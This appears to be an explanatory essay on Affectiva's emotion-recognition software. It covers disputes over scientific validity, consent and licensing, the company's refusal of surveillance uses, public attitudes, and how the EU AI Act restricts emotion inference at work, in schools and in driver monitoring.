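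El Kaliouby accepted part of the criticism in 2019, when she called the science of mapping movements to feelings "less well understood". She also told Should This Exist? that clients in China had complained that the software didn't work there. The company found that the software had missed a subtle smile of politeness, and fixed the problem by adding examples to the training data. The story supports her view that better data can improve the software, but it also supports Barrett's view, because the raised lip corners expressed politeness rather than happiness.

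Affectiva was more defiant after the sale. In an undated introduction to its response, it wrote that the criticisms "are not relevant" to its technology as market researchers use it. In *Face Value*, a blog post published by May 2023, it explained that most of its work measures individual facial movements instead of the six "classic" emotions that Barrett discusses. It said its analysts know which commercial people are watching and often have survey answers to help them interpret a smile or frown. It also said that scientists hadn't reached a consensus and that its measurements were related to sales and other outcomes.

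The point about context is persuasive. An analyst who sees thousands of people smile at a joke has good reason to think they found it funny, and individual errors matter less in an average. A link between the scores and sales would make the scores useful to an advertiser even if nobody knew exactly what each person felt, but it wouldn't show that the software had identified the feeling correctly.

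The point about facial movements is less convincing. Barrett doesn't dispute that software can detect a scowl. Barrett and colleagues also say their conclusions apply to every emotion category that scientists have studied, not just the six, and Pang had advertised "9 different emotions" in July 2022. The review's five authors did reach a consensus despite their different starting points, but that doesn't settle the question for the whole field.

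People can give informed consent to an advertising test even if the software often misreads individuals, provided the company describes the test accurately. The company could say that software will score people's facial movements and that analysts will interpret the averages. If it says only that it will measure people's emotions, it promises more than the evidence supports. Accuracy matters more to a driver or a job applicant, because the software is judging one person and its errors aren't averaged out across a group.

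### If the software gets emotions right

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had the opposite worry. He told Should This Exist? in 2019 that "people have a right to their own thoughts", and he expected software to become better than humans at reading emotions. It might detect a flash of anger on someone's face too brief for other people to notice. The angry person could then get into trouble even after controlling the anger and doing the right thing.

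El Kaliouby replied, "We're not in the business of reading your thoughts." She said the software could detect a nod or a smile but had "no idea what's going on in your head", which she thought should stay private. When Fake objected that people find it hard to hide their emotions, el Kaliouby said she hoped people would want to share these signals because they got something valuable in return. She added that if they felt they had to keep a poker face all the time, "then I think we failed".

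Her first answer relies on the same gap between movements and feelings that Barrett emphasises. That gap protects people only while it exists, and Affectiva's business is partly an attempt to close it. In a later sales sheet, Affectiva said organisations need to understand customers without making them think about their feelings "or even realize how they feel". In the same document, the company said it measures these responses with people's consent. Both statements can be true, but someone who doesn't realise how they feel can't know in advance what they are agreeing to reveal.

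El Kaliouby's second answer, about value, gives people a reason to agree but doesn't solve this problem. A survey participant can read a question before deciding whether to answer it, but someone who agrees to be recorded has much less control over what their face reveals. If the software becomes as good as Altman expected, people will need to be able to refuse at the start and to see and delete what it inferred afterwards.

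## Which uses Affectiva refused, and the case for common rules

People under covert surveillance have no chance to refuse, so the company that makes the software has to refuse for them. El Kaliouby said on the podcast Should This Exist? in 2019 that when she and Picard left MIT, they sat at Picard's kitchen table and discussed which of about 20 possible uses for their work to rule out. They excluded security and surveillance, where she thought Affectiva could "make a ton of money".

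### The offer of 2011

By el Kaliouby's account, their decision was tested in 2011, when Affectiva was a couple of months from shutting down. The venture arm of an intelligence agency wanted to invest about $40 million, mainly so that it could use the technology for surveillance and lie detection. Affectiva turned down the investment.

The sum is more than half of what Smart Eye paid for the whole company ten years later. El Kaliouby gave the figure herself, eight years after the event. An Associated Press story in Inquirer Technology, *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (2018), describes the investor as a CIA-backed venture fund but gives no sum or year. It also relies on el Kaliouby, and neither account includes a comment from the fund.

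Affectiva found money elsewhere. *Affectiva*, a Harvard student essay from about 2020, mentions a strategic investment by Kantar, WPP's market research subsidiary. WPP announced the investment in July 2011. El Kaliouby didn't say whether Kantar was already interested when she refused the fund, and refusing would have taken much more courage if it wasn't.

Her position was fairly consistent after that. In 2015 Smithsonian magazine suggested that, with more research, the software could help to watch airport crowds, spot shoplifters or detect lies. It reported that el Kaliouby had resisted such uses. In 2018 she told the Associated Press that the company had shunned "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff".

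In 2019, Zijderveld told MIT Technology Review that Affectiva avoided surveillance and security work if people had no chance to opt in, and that it had turned down business for this reason. Her rule is slightly different from el Kaliouby's, which excludes an airport system even if every passenger signs a form. Zijderveld's might allow such a system, although passengers who must sign or miss their flight have little real choice.

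### What the licence required

Affectiva could refuse an investor once, but it had to control how customers used its software for as long as they used it. At first it made the SDK easy to get. In October 2016, according to App Developer Magazine's *How Emotion AI is becoming a real opportunity for developers*, the company had recently made it free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, and larger ones could try it for free.

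By February 2019, Zijderveld said, Affectiva had become "a lot more strict" about licensing than it had been perhaps a few years earlier. According to the Harvard essay, developers by then had to get the SDK through iMotions, and opening it up again would reduce Affectiva's control over how people used it.

El Kaliouby said in 2019 that the licence prohibited uses without people's consent, and Zijderveld also cited licence agreements as a safeguard. Neither quoted the clause, so it is unclear what counted as consent. They didn't mention audits or any customer losing a licence, and no evidence has emerged that Affectiva checked what its SDK customers told the people they recorded.

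Affectiva would have had difficulty checking whether customers followed its rules. It supplies the consent form for the advertising tests that Pang described, but SDK developers decide for themselves what to ask users. If the analysis also runs on the user's device, Affectiva never receives the video, which makes violations harder to notice.

Even without an audit, Affectiva knew about Cloverleaf's supermarket shelf, which analysed shoppers passively, because it promoted the product on its own blog in 2017. Either the consent condition came later, or Affectiva did not apply it to this customer.

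iMotions still sells the SDK. In December 2026 its sales page, iMotions' *Affectiva SDK*, offers a free two-week trial and a commercial licence "adapted to your use case". It suggests uses in advertising, healthcare and driver monitoring, but doesn't mention consent or any excluded uses. The licence itself may cover both.

Noldus sells a competing program called FaceReader. The company's *Use Limitations; Liability; Indemnification*, updated in July 2026, forbids customers to collect biometric data without the person's prior informed consent. It also excludes use in weapons, lie detection, court evidence and security surveillance in public spaces. The terms limit the software to research and training, which would rule out a shop display like Cloverleaf's even if shoppers agreed.

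Enforcement is weak here too. Noldus says it may withdraw support or end the licence if it "notices" a use it doesn't approve, but it doesn't promise to look for one. Customers must also cover Noldus's losses from legal claims over how they use the software, which gives them a reason to be careful but mainly protects Noldus. Publishing the terms lets other people help enforce them. Someone who finds out that a FaceReader customer recorded them without asking can read the rule and complain to Noldus.

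### Politics, advertising and jobs

El Kaliouby was once enthusiastic about politics as a market, telling HuffPost in 2012 that political polling was "another big area for us". Affectiva had measured about 100 people's reactions to the third presidential debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and found that Democrats and Republicans both responded well to Obama's jokes. She imagined politicians getting this feedback live and using it to improve their message, and said, "I do see that happening." When the interviewer asked about manipulation, she said she doubted it would be "super easy".

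By 2019 el Kaliouby said she "particularly" worried about the use of emotion recognition in political advertising. She told *Should This Exist?* that a smirk often signals doubt, so an autocratic government could show people a political message and punish those who smirked. She had described a similar danger to the Associated Press a year earlier.

The software might measure the same smirk in both cases, but the debate study's results described about 100 people as a group, while the autocrat would want to know who had smirked. Consent and averaging can protect the viewers in a study like the debate one. They don't protect voters who later see a message that a campaign refined by measuring other people's facial reactions, because the campaign never recorded those voters and so didn't need their consent.

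Commercial advertising has the same problem. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told Should This Exist? that advertising could use feedback to make people want things they would prefer not to want, such as Oreos at midnight. El Kaliouby accepted that someone could use her technology to influence what people buy or how they vote, but said "we're already in this world", because companies already use personal data to target ads. That is true, but it doesn't justify making the targeting more effective. Affectiva mostly limited how its customers collected data, and left them largely free to use the results for persuasion.

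El Kaliouby and Zijderveld did not name hiring as off limits. Smithsonian magazine raised the idea of an airline screening applicants' smiles in 2015, but that doesn't show that Affectiva had such a customer. An employer can easily ask applicants for consent, so hiring could satisfy the licence condition. But an applicant who refuses may miss out on the job, or reasonably fear that they will.

Neither use had much public support. Greene, in *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020), cites a 2019 UK poll in which 4% of people approved of employers analysing candidates' faces for personality and mood. In a US poll that year, 15% found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, while 54% did not. Greene notes that some of the Americans may have been objecting to identification rather than emotion recognition.

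### If one company refuses, another may agree

Ito's second objection applied to everything Affectiva had ruled out. "If you don't do it, somebody else can," he said, because once people know that something is possible, another company can make a business of it. He compared el Kaliouby to the scientists who came to regret their work on the atom bomb but had little power to "uninvent" it.

El Kaliouby replied that Affectiva had clear licensing terms and that she saw it as her responsibility to educate the public about good and bad uses. She then conceded, "Joi's right." In 2012, she had predicted that somebody would eventually do something "that's not opt-in".

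Evidence already supported his view. In 2018 Google said it would leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Robert Work, the former official who launched the programme, told the Associated Press that other companies would continue the work. Start-ups were divided too. Kairos refused to sell face recognition to the police, while Neurala was building software to help police body cameras find a person in a crowd.

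Refusing can still protect some people. The viewers in the 2011 Super Bowl experiment had let Affectiva use their face videos for research. If the company had taken the $40 million, those recordings could have helped develop a lie detector. Another company could still build one, but it would have to collect its own recordings.

The objection is stronger over the long run, because a company that turns down money may fall behind those that take it. El Kaliouby said whoever has the most data "potentially wins", and she believed the Chinese government had the most face video. A rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage, at least within the countries that adopted it.

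### The campaign for common rules

In October 2017 Affectiva joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded to work on the ethics of AI. In the announcement, el Kaliouby advocated opt-in and consent, but said that the company "especially" believed in giving people "value that compels them to share this data". The word "compels" was unfortunate, since people who feel compelled to share their data aren't consenting freely.

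For the Partnership's report, Greene spoke to more than 200 people in companies, government, universities, campaign groups and the media over 12 months. The report explains how companies use the technology and offers questions for discussion, such as who can see the results when software detects depression. These questions could help careful companies, but any company is free to ignore them. Affectiva also ran its own conference, the Emotion AI Summit, where it could present its views, but this gave it no authority over competitors.

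MIT Technology Review described the company as "lobbying" for opt-in standards in 2019, but didn't name a bill or a regulator. In the interview, Zijderveld talked about the Partnership and el Kaliouby's public speaking, and said that Affectiva would advocate for change to the extent that "a 50 person startup can do that". She had little confidence in the politicians who would have to write the rules. She said that the senators who had asked Facebook's leadership how it made money didn't understand it and needed educating.

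El Kaliouby's own request to governments for "thoughtful regulation" was just as general. It did not specify who would enforce an opt-in rule or whether governments should ban some uses even when people agree to them. An opt-in rule would also have suited Affectiva commercially. The company already had millions of videos that it said people had agreed to provide, while rivals that recorded crowds without asking would have had to change their methods.

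### When consent isn't enough

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi studied how people feel about emotion recognition when consent is taken for granted. Two groups of US adults rated 56 scenarios, which combined two settings (work and healthcare), two kinds of data (the face, or speech and text) and 14 purposes. One group had 300 members and was representative of the country by sex, age and race. The other had 385 members, who were people of colour, people with mental illness or people of minority genders. In every scenario, participants were asked to assume that they had consented, and that the employer or healthcare provider would keep the information indefinitely but normally not share it.

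They rated their comfort from 0 to 100, and their judgments were generally unfavourable. For an employer that analyses workers' faces to learn about their wellbeing, the researchers' statistical model predicted a rating of 36.6 in the representative sample and 34.2 in the other. These figures are predictions for a participant with certain reference characteristics, not averages.

Comfort rose most, by 6.4 and 7.0 points in the two samples, when the employer's purpose was to identify workers who might harm others. It fell by 3.5 and 3.7 points when the purpose was to infer each person's mental health. Using speech or text instead of the face added 2.7 and 4.3 points. Even with the most acceptable purpose and the more acceptable kind of data, predicted comfort is only about 46 in each sample, which is below the midpoint.

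The study can't show how much consent helped, because every scenario included it. But it does suggest that consent isn't enough to make people comfortable, even though many purposes implied a benefit to them. Roemmich and Andalibi add that consent can be coercive when one side has much more power, which may have contributed to the low ratings.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, made this argument about schools to the Dutch data protection authority. Its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) called student consent "virtually impossible" because students often can't withdraw it or move to another school. EPIC wants governments to ban emotion recognition everywhere. Its argument about power doesn't justify a ban that broad, since someone can close an advertising survey without losing a job or a school place. EPIC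 therefore also relies on evidence that the technology is inaccurate and biased.

The EU has chosen a narrower ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons but not for consent. The Act's preamble, which iMotions quotes in a statement on the law, gives "the imbalance of power" in these settings as one reason for the ban. An employer that got every worker to sign a consent form could therefore meet Affectiva's licence condition, as el Kaliouby described it, and still break EU law.

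People may have to agree even where an exception applies. MorphCast, another emotion recognition company, requires in its terms that customers who rely on a medical or safety purpose at work document it in advance and obtain everyone's explicit consent.

iMotions argues that the ban doesn't cover research in which the participants merely happen to be students or employees, provided they consent. But it advises customers to avoid studying students in lectures, tests or exams until the law is clearer. This is a seller's interpretation, and iMotions wrote it before the European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025.

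Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which puts further duties on the companies that make and use it. Those duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Drivers

Driver monitoring is the best case for using a camera without asking each time. In 2018, Affectiva launched a product for cars that checks drivers for signs of drowsiness and distraction so that the car can respond. Zijderveld said the company collected examples by studying people such as shift workers who drive home in the middle of the night. El Kaliouby told Should This Exist? that countries agreed on the need for sensors in cars, and that China was pushing for regulation of "passive" safety monitoring.

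Cloverleaf's shelf was passive too, but a shopper who avoids its sensor harms nobody. A driver who falls asleep can kill people who had no say in whether the camera was on. If drivers could opt out, those most likely to fall asleep might be the ones who did. The law can instead limit what happens to the data. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires drowsiness and distraction warnings in new cars, but bars sharing the data with third parties and requires that it be deleted immediately after processing.

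The safety argument justifies only the monitoring that safety requires. The AI Act's preamble doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, and gives the detection of tiredness in professional drivers as an example. But a camera that detects yawns may also be able to score smiles, and iMotions' SDK does both. A delivery company in the EU could use such a camera to wake drowsy drivers. If the company also used the camera to rate how cheerful they were, the Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition would apply, even if the drivers had signed a consent form.
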